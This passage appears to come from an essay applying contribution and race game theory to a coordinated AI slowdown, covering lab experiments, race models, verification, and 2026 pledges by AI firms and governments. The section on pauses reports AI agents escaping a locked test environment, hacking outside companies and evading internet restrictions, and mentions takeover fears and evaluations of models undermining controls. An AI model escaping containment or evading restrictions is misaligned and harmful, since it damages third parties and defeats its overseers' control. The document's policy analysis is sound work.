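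That equilibrium disappears if just one player, A, can watch another, B. Suppose nobody is expected to give, but B contributes in the first round. A now knows that one more token will complete the project and that the third player, who has seen nothing, will not supply it. A gains 2 by giving up 1, so he contributes. B can foresee this and so has a reason to go first. As under Tajika's one-gift rule, A cannot wait for B to complete the project, because B has nothing left to give.

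The players mostly behaved this way. Players who could be seen but could see nobody tended to contribute early, while those who could see someone but could not be seen tended to wait. The tendency to contribute early was strongest when the players formed a line, with one watching a second who watched a third, and these groups did well.

Groups had more trouble when two players were in identical positions, for example when both could see the same person or when each could see the other. Neither knew who should go first, or who should give if only one more token was needed. Duffy and colleagues' three players were always in this situation because they had the same chips and information. A campaign might therefore do better by asking one donor to go first than by giving everyone the same information and waiting.

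### When a missed target brings a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) made groups that failed risk losing money, rather than only miss a benefit as in the experiments so far. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group had raised €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it had not, all six risked losing that money. The chance of this loss was 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment. Players never got their contributions back.

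If everyone pays a fair share of the target, which is €20, each player is certain to keep €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only when the risk is 90 per cent.

Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. The groups evidently understood the incentives, but half still failed at 90 per cent, even though cooperation was an equilibrium at that risk. If the other five players pay €20 each, the sixth can pay €20 and keep the other €20, or pay nothing and have a one in ten chance of keeping €40. Players therefore didn't need the threat of punishment to make them pay. They only had to divide the burden, but some groups failed to do so even with ten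 rounds in which they could see each other's contributions.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, players knew the exact threshold they had to reach. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when the threshold is uncertain. Groups of ten could exchange proposals and non-binding pledges before contributing. When the threshold was known, most groups coordinated well enough to avoid the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

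Suppose that each of ten players will lose €15 if the group misses a target, and that each unit of contribution costs €1. If the players know the target and the group is one unit short, a player who contributes that unit avoids a €15 loss. Now suppose that the target is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 units, and that players learn it only after all contributions are made. Each additional unit within that range then reduces the risk of loss by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who contributes it. Because contributing benefits the group but leaves the individual player worse off, uncertainty about the target turns a coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma.

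If the range is only 10 units wide, one more unit reduces the risk by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to its giver, so he has a reason to pay again. This incentive disappears at a range of 15 units, where a unit is worth exactly what it costs. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range and found such a dividing line in practice. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small, but almost never did when it was large.

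Research that narrows down a threshold may therefore not increase cooperation until the remaining uncertainty falls below that level. The result also weakens the case for stepwise contributions to such projects. Marx and Matthews's plans rely on a jump in benefits at the last payment. If nobody knows which payment will be the last, each of many payments has only a small chance of triggering the jump, and that may not be enough to justify any of them.

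### Groups of three to ten, playing for a few dollars

Most players in these experiments were students, in groups of three to ten. In the version of Duffy and colleagues' experiment with the jump, a participant would have earned $14.00 if nobody had ever contributed and $18.50 if every group had followed the fair plan in all 15 games, including $5 for turning up in both cases. Cooperating for the whole session was therefore worth $4.50 to each player, and the jump was worth only 10 cents a game.

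Low stakes cast most doubt on the finding that extra rounds raise giving even without feedback. A chip given by mistake cost its giver a net 5 cents, so participants had little reason to be careful. People risking a large part of their savings would probably make fewer such mistakes, and extra rounds might then raise giving by less.

The evidence that people give more after seeing others give is stronger, because Duffy et al. and Battaglini et al. found it in quite different games. It does not show why people do this, because a player who follows Marx and Matthews's plan, one who likes to return a favour and one who dislikes being exploited would all behave in much the same way.

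Laboratory experiments also remove difficulties that real contributors face. The computer counted every contribution correctly and enforced the rule against withdrawals, and each participant decided only for himself. A donor to a real campaign may doubt the published total, and a government that promises to contribute for ten years may be voted out before the ten years are over.

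## Whether a collective AI slowdown fits the models

AI companies and governments could lower the danger from advanced AI by developing it more slowly, but each would rather the others did the slowing. The problem resembles a joint project, which suggests that developers who would refuse to stop all at once might still slow down in small, visible steps. A search found no work that applies the Admati–Perry or Marx–Matthews games to this problem, so the comparison below is a tentative first attempt.

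*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) comes closest. It models AI researchers who give up a fraction of what they have if they follow a proposed norm of good practice, and nothing if they ignore it. But the model is evolutionary, meaning that strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. No researcher in it plans a series of contributions and watches whether the others make theirs.

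### Races for a prize

Most formal work on AI competition describes a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can save time by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues more generally that competition could leave AI companies with too little reason to develop the technology responsibly, and so create a collective action problem.

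Han and co-authors study races that last many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work, and the unsafe ones have an advantage in reaching a large final prize. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers also earn income each round by dividing a market in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1, and a developer who skips them works twice as fast. If both are careful, each earns 5 − 1 = 4. If one skips the precautions, he earns 6.67 and his careful rival earns 2.33. He gains 2.67, of which 1 is the cost he saves and 1.67 is business he takes from his rival. A defaulter in the 12-chip game gains only the cost he saves.

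Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, show how the size of the lead determines the kind of game. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a country which accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. But if either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss from accidents, misuse or war. If this loss is 5, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoners' dilemma. If it is 20, neither accelerates as long as it expects the other to hold back, and they are in a coordination game.

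### What a developer contributes

In a slowdown, a developer's contribution is the progress it gives up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero to full. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A leading firm that slows down therefore gives up profit to protect both firms, much as a player gives up a chip for everyone's benefit.

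A collective slowdown differs from the 12-chip game in how contributions add up. One player can supply another's missing chip, but no developer can pause on a rival's behalf. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind does not improve safety by pausing, and a leader's pause achieves little if the other firm soon overtakes it. Developers' inability to substitute for one another helps cooperation in one way, because none of them can finish a collective slowdown alone. In Marx and Matthews's model, the threat to stop contributing loses force near completion because a player may prefer to finish the project alone.

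Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each company's research adds its own share of the risk, so restraint does add up as chips do. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies finish this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that caps the share of computing power each may spend on making its systems more capable. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls by much less than under the common rule. These figures come from an invented scenario and are not estimates of real companies or risks.

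Delay also has no fixed return. A chip in the account is always worth half a chip to each player, but a month's delay is valuable only if people learn something during it. Some of the danger in Gan's model comes from having powerful systems in use, and a slower company spends longer at each level of capability. If safety research made no progress, slowing down would only prolong that danger. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level by 64 per cent, which is why delay is worthwhile in the model.

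### A pause can end

Lost time is sunk in that a company never gets back the profits it would have earned during a pause, but it may recover some of the lost progress. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a company that holds back has more computing power by the time it reaches the harder stages. Halving the share of computing power used for capability research delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

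More importantly, a developer can end a pause, whereas contributors cannot take back their contributions. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can return to full speed at any time. They show that two firms that start level can stay at the safe pace forever if and only if each prefers this to a permanent race, provided that the risk is not too high and safety research keeps up. If either firm departs from the safe pace, both race from then on. This threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival who races.

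These firms adopt the safe pace at once. They don't need to approach it gradually because they can reverse it, just as the two countries in Lockwood and Thomas's model could put all their missiles into storage in the first round because they could take them out again. The argument that cooperation has to grow slowly because nobody can undo it is therefore weak for a slowdown that means running fewer experiments, though it would be stronger for one that meant dismantling data centres.

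In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is final, so a firm that has stopped can no longer punish anyone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both still stop by the time the danger outweighs the profit from further progress, because the last firm still racing would then choose to stop in its own interest. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, never stopping can also be an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain. A firm gains little by stopping first if its rival will keep racing for a long time before finding out.

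### Where a jump might come from

A slowdown may lack the definite jump in payoff that makes the last contribution worthwhile in Marx and Matthews's model. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for a jump, because the risk is zero as long as safety research keeps up with the leading firm and may jump as soon as the research falls behind. With such a jump, the last weeks of a pause that let safety research catch up would be worth far more than the earlier weeks. In Gan's model, however, the risk falls smoothly as safety knowledge accumulates, so no single month brings a sudden drop in risk.

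Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, or where the threshold lies if there is one. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that this kind of doubt is enough to make cooperation collapse. A slowdown also differs from a shelter or a streetlight because the developers have to keep restraining themselves after they reach the goal, for as long as the danger lasts.

Verification is a more promising source of a jump. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay for monitoring to catch secret work. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection for long enough, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes development. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 +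 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

Monitoring deters anyone only if it reaches this level, at which point it makes the agreement possible. A verification system therefore looks much like a threshold good, with a large benefit from the last part of the work. Countries could also build it in stages. Each could admit a few inspectors or register some of its chips, then do more if the other did the same. A country that missed a stage would avoid the burden of that stage but would not pull ahead in AI. Stepwise contribution may therefore suit building a verification system better than it suits the slowdown itself.

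The theory does not quite settle this, because in Gan's model countries pay for the whole system at the start, and the only cost is money. He cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. If inspectors learn secrets, a country that admits them first risks giving its rival an advantage.

### Stakes that change from month to month

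In the 12-chip game, a chip is worth as much in the fourth round as in the first, but in Gan's pause agreement the temptation to cheat grows over time. This happens even if both countries comply perfectly, because their computing power keeps growing. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

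As the pause goes on, inspectors have less time to notice cheating, so deterring it requires more monitoring. The two countries will not pay more for monitoring than they gain from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, the best monitoring they will pay for would take 18 months on average to find a cheat. This deters cheating only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but at twice the cost they could not make one at all. If both countries committed to the same amount of safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5, because the pause would be more valuable to each.

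The dates depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. But the mechanism is a problem for any plan with many small steps. In Marx and Matthews's game, perfectly patient players lose nothing from extra rounds, which make each contribution easier to sustain. If the time available for answering a breach is shrinking, it may run out before a plan spread over several years reaches its last step, so the small steps would have to follow each other quickly.

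### How soon the others find out

Duffy and colleagues' players saw the exact total after every round. AI companies can see which products their rivals have released, but a company may use a stronger system internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose two firms have agreed to work at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed for six months before the other finds out. The firm that cheated is then ahead by three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead for good because both firms race at the same pace from then on.

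When the risk is in a middle range, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased systems, and name METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, as an example.

Their formula for the lead also implies a reason for small steps that holds even if the steps can be reversed. Six months of undetected cheating would give a lead of six months if the firms had agreed to stop completely, but only 0.6 months if they had agreed to slow down by a tenth. Developers who cannot yet see each other's work clearly might therefore begin with a slight slowdown and go further as verification improves. But a slight slowdown may not be enough for safety research to keep up.

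More information does not always help. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases as teams know more about each other, a result they call surprising. Each team in that model chooses only once, so information about rivals can affect how much risk it takes but gives it no later chance to punish them. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* do respond to each other, but quicker detection can still do harm, because a firm that will soon hear that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the news before stopping itself.

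### When defaulting wins a lead

An AI slowdown differs most from the contribution games in what a defaulter gains. Gan models competing companies that have two reasons to race. Each company bears only part of the danger it adds (ordinary free riding), and finishing sooner improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the gap between the probability of catastrophe when companies race and the probability under a common rule. How much of the gap each reason explains depends on which he removes first, so he averages the two orders. The prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap if racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent risk. These shares are rough, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race as fast as the scenario assumed. Even so, a model with free riding alone may leave out about half of the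 problem.

The 12-chip game can show how a prize affects a stepwise plan. The numbers are chosen for simple arithmetic and do not measure anything about AI. Suppose that players can divide their chips, and that a player who skips a payment saves his chips and also receives a prize, which he gets only if he never returns to the project.

In the four-round plan of one chip each, a player who skips the last payment saves a net half chip but loses the one-chip jump. A fixed prize of more than half a chip therefore makes skipping worthwhile, and players then won't make the earlier payments either.

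Smaller steps help a little. If the players pay half a chip each over eight rounds, skipping the last payment saves a net quarter of a chip, so the plan can withstand a prize of up to 0.75. With 40 rounds the limit is 0.95. The limit can never exceed 1, the size of the jump, because a defaulter in the last round has nothing else to lose. If the prize is larger than that, a player will skip the last payment however small it is.

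The result is quite different if the prize depends on how much the others give up in the same round. Suppose a defaulter gains half a chip for every chip the other two give up in that round.

| Number of rounds | Each player's payment per round | Net saving from skipping the last payment | Largest prize the last round can withstand | Prize at half of what the others pay that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
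| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The four-round plan fails because the prize is 1, and the plan holds in the last round only if the prize is at most 0.5. The eight-round plan works because smaller payments reduce both the prize and the saving. If the prize were one chip for every chip the others paid, ten rounds would be enough.

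The rule that a defaulter cannot return also matters, because without it very small steps could make a fixed prize more tempting. In the 40-round plan, a player who skipped round 39 could take the prize and then finish the project himself in round 40. He would contribute 0.4 chips, only 0.2 more than the two payments he owed, so he would gain from taking any fixed prize above 0.2. Among plans with equal payments, one with ten rounds would then be best, and players would keep to it for prizes of up to 0.8.

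### Which kind of prize an AI race offers

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead gained from a breach is of the proportional kind, since it grows with the size of the agreed slowdown and the time it takes to discover the breach. The prize in Gan's pause agreement is fixed, so a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, however small its first secret step was.

Abraham and colleagues' model lies in between when the countries choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. If either country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round. Suppose that coming first is again worth an extra 12 to a country that accelerates alone, that the expected loss from accelerated development is 5, and that earnings before AGI are the same in every case. A country that breaks the agreement accelerates alone for only one round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance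 of arriving in that round, the expected value of this advantage is 1.2. That is less than the expected loss of 5 from the race that follows, so the country keeps to the agreement, although it would have accelerated if it had only one choice.

Shorter rounds therefore help here too, because they make a cheat less likely to win before the other side can respond. But the agreement fails if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above 42 per cent, since the advantage is then worth more than 5. Abraham and colleagues hold this chance constant but acknowledge that it might rise as technology advances. If it does, the prize for a single round of cheating keeps growing, and a race that began with a proportional prize comes to resemble one with a fixed prize. Small steps would then work better early in a slowdown than late, when developers believe the winning system is close.

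### A lead that may be worth little

One reply is that nobody gains much by winning a race to build something unsafe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and allows the harms of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to outweigh the benefits of getting there first. In that case, self-interest can lead both states to a moratorium. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is high enough, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival who never does. If the risk is low, however, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace at all.

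Danger alone is enough to make developers hold back only if it is very great. In a discussion of the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author notes that holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does only if disaster is certain. The required probability is lower if the loser's unsafe system could also cause a disaster. In practice, the choice depends on how much risk the developers themselves see. A company that believes its methods are safe may consider the prize worth having even if everyone else thinks it worthless.

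A lead may also be too short to matter. In Gan's pause agreement, if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does not respond, the follower overtakes the paused leader. But the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance as a means of coercion, and Gan assumes that it is.

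Another reply is that developers will meet again on other matters. Governments trade with each other, and companies need customers, suppliers and licences. Whatever a defaulter would lose in these later dealings has the same effect as a larger jump. If a player who defaulted lost future business worth one chip, the four-round plan could withstand a fixed prize of up to 1.5 chips instead of 0.5. A sanction works the same way. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies developers who may sign a binding agreement to work safely and who face sanctions if they break it. In all the short races it covers, this arrangement leads to good outcomes for society.

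The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that such arguments depend on the game continuing, whereas a race to superintelligence could end it. Abraham and colleagues' model partly addresses this objection, because AGI also ends their repeated game, and the threat to race still works as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. The model does not address a developer who is confident of winning before the others find out. Lost trade and sanctions would hardly deter such a developer, who would expect the new system to confer enough strength to ignore both.

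## Slowdown pledges by AI developers and governments

In 2026, AI companies, their employees and the governments of the United States and China made a series of promises about developing AI more carefully. Nobody presented these as moves in a contribution game, but five questions show how closely they resemble one: what each party gives up, whether it can take that back, whether the others can see it, whether its next step depends on theirs, and whether there is a stated goal, like the 12 chips in the running example. Most of the promises look weak on the first question, because the parties offered information or access without slowing down.

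### A promise to pause alone

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards that each level would require. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. (GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.)

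Anthropic was promising to give up real progress, and the goal was fairly clear, since any pause would last until the safeguards were ready. But the promise did not depend on what rivals did, so the company risked ending up like a player in a contribution game who puts in 4 chips alone. Anthropic could also withdraw the promise at any time, because it wrote the policy itself.

Anthropic narrowed its safety pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company as reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions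 to avoid slowing development*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

The executive's complaint is common among players whose partners give nothing. Officially, Anthropic went further and claimed that a lone pause could leave everyone worse off, whereas a lone gift in the 12-chip game always benefits the other players. If Anthropic is right, a developer cannot start a collective slowdown by slowing a little and waiting to see who follows, because even the first step does harm until others join in. It would need a pledge that takes effect only when the others have made the same one. The claim is hard to check, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. It also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, which any company may believe of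 itself.

Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition takes rivals into account but does not encourage them to hold back. On that condition alone, a competitor that wanted Anthropic to pause would first have to fall well behind, which would be much worse for the competitor than pausing together.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with published risk reports and outside reviews. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It exchanged a promise about speed for promises about disclosure, which one developer can more easily keep on its own. Anthropic can still revise these promises, and by the end of May it had listed three further versions of the policy.

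### A request for brakes, and two companies that stopped

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

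The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were not calling for a slower pace now. They gave up nothing themselves and could not commit their employers. They resemble players who ask for a running total and a trustworthy collector before anyone contributes. This order makes sense because Marx and Matthews's plans fail if nobody can see the total. But the signatories did not name a level of danger at which governments should use the tools, or say how much developers should then slow down.

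By then OpenAI had paused some of its model training. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to do so. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after another agent got round restrictions on internet access. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

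These pauses are the clearest cases in 2026 of developers giving up progress, and at least some of the lost time can't be recovered. But neither company offered its pause to the other or asked for anything in return. A company that stops training because its agents keep breaking out is protecting itself, like a player who would put in his chip even without partners because he gets back more than the chip costs him. Outsiders also learned of the pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements. The pauses are therefore poor evidence for or against the idea that developers would restrain themselves for each other's sake.

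### Anthropic goes first

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a devotion that alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

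He also argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could use the time to study how models misbehave. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and researchers had little to learn from them. Present models do misbehave in these ways. His argument addresses the doubt about whether delay brings any benefit, although nobody has measured how much an extra year would improve safety.

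Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give "embedded evaluators", outside experts working inside the company, much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same that day, 12 September.

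This looks like Schelling's first instalment with an unusually quick reply, except that Anthropic's step did not depend on OpenAI's, and Amodei did not say what Anthropic would do next if its rivals matched it or failed to. He also wrote that companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. In Marx and Matthews's game, players contribute now because the others' later contributions depend on it, so a list of steps without that dependence gives nobody a reason to continue.

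Neither company promised to slow down at this stage. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". The first step requires a company to give up some confidentiality and staff time, but it is still a reasonable place to begin. Amodei called it the key step for making any later commitment verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh suggested evaluators for much the same purpose.

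The second step lacks a size and a condition. For example, Anthropic might offer to cut the computing power it uses for capability research by a tenth for three months, provided evaluators confirmed the same cut at OpenAI. Each company would then know what it had to do and what it would get in return. One obstacle is that, as Amodei notes, some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will need government support.

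### The evaluators arrive

No one could compare Altman's pledge with OpenAI's actions until two months later. Anthropic moved sooner, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the non-profit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

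The terms differ a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, including a narrower arrangement with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and published extracts from Apollo's agreement describe the terms for two of OpenAI's groups.

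| Evaluator | Team or length | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
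| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Independent conclusions for OpenAI and the public |

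The promised evaluators arrived at both companies, but OpenAI's arrangement is weaker than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

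thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He quotes a term that bears on what outsiders can learn. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say that it refused. This last right is valuable, because readers can at least tell where the view was blocked.

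Before the work began, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. It added that Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI dismissed three employees that month and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

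Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive payment from it for this work. METR's presence makes this less worrying.

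Developers can now see that their rivals have given evaluators access, but not yet whether those rivals are slowing down, because the four groups at OpenAI are checking its models and safeguards and none is assigned to measure its pace. If the companies later agreed on a limit, people with this kind of access would be well placed to confirm that it was being kept.

It is also too early to say that Anthropic's example prompted OpenAI's response. Regulators and the public were putting pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and the company had made a similar promise at the White House between Altman's pledge and the November pilot.

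### An accord without amounts

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The steps are voluntary, and the government signalled that it would not regulate for now.

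The accord brings together more companies than Anthropic and OpenAI had managed by themselves. Its structure resembles a one-shot game in which players announce their contributions but nobody collects them. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as before. Each company can decide how much access counts as an audit, and no signatory's obligations grow if the others meet theirs.

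A weak common standard may still influence companies that would ignore a demanding one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord as a reason for its November pilot. This worries thezvi because OpenAI did not also mention Altman's stronger pledge. If companies can choose which of their promises to answer to, they will tend to choose the easier one.

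Evaluation results are also hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A company's safety is closer to the hidden effort in Curello's model than to the chips that players could count in Duffy and colleagues' experiment. Computing power or the length of a pause would be easier to measure, which is one reason to prefer pledges about them.

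### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent says that neither side should have illusions about their differences and that they will take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, but the article quotes no concession from him.

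Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. VOA does not say whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

Schelling would have called this a preparatory bargain, a practice deal before a larger one. Neither government gives up any AI development. The warning channel is useful to both even if they never agree on anything else, so no threat is needed to sustain it. The understanding on military decisions is closer to a real concession, since a military that waits for a human to decide may act more slowly than an enemy that doesn't. But neither side can easily check the other's command systems, and without a written text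 they may interpret the understanding differently.

Amodei's third step would go further, and he combines it with pressure on China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models against theft, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He argues that a secure lead gives democratic countries time to be careful. In a contribution game, though, every player whose contributions the group needs must gain from the finished project. Export controls make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also reduce what China could expect to gain from a joint slowdown.

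The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, read the proposal that way. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's description of the essay as an attempt "to curb China's Al development". A conditional agreement might ease this difficulty by giving China access to some chips in return for verified limits on how it used them, although Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during talks.

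### From voluntary steps to law

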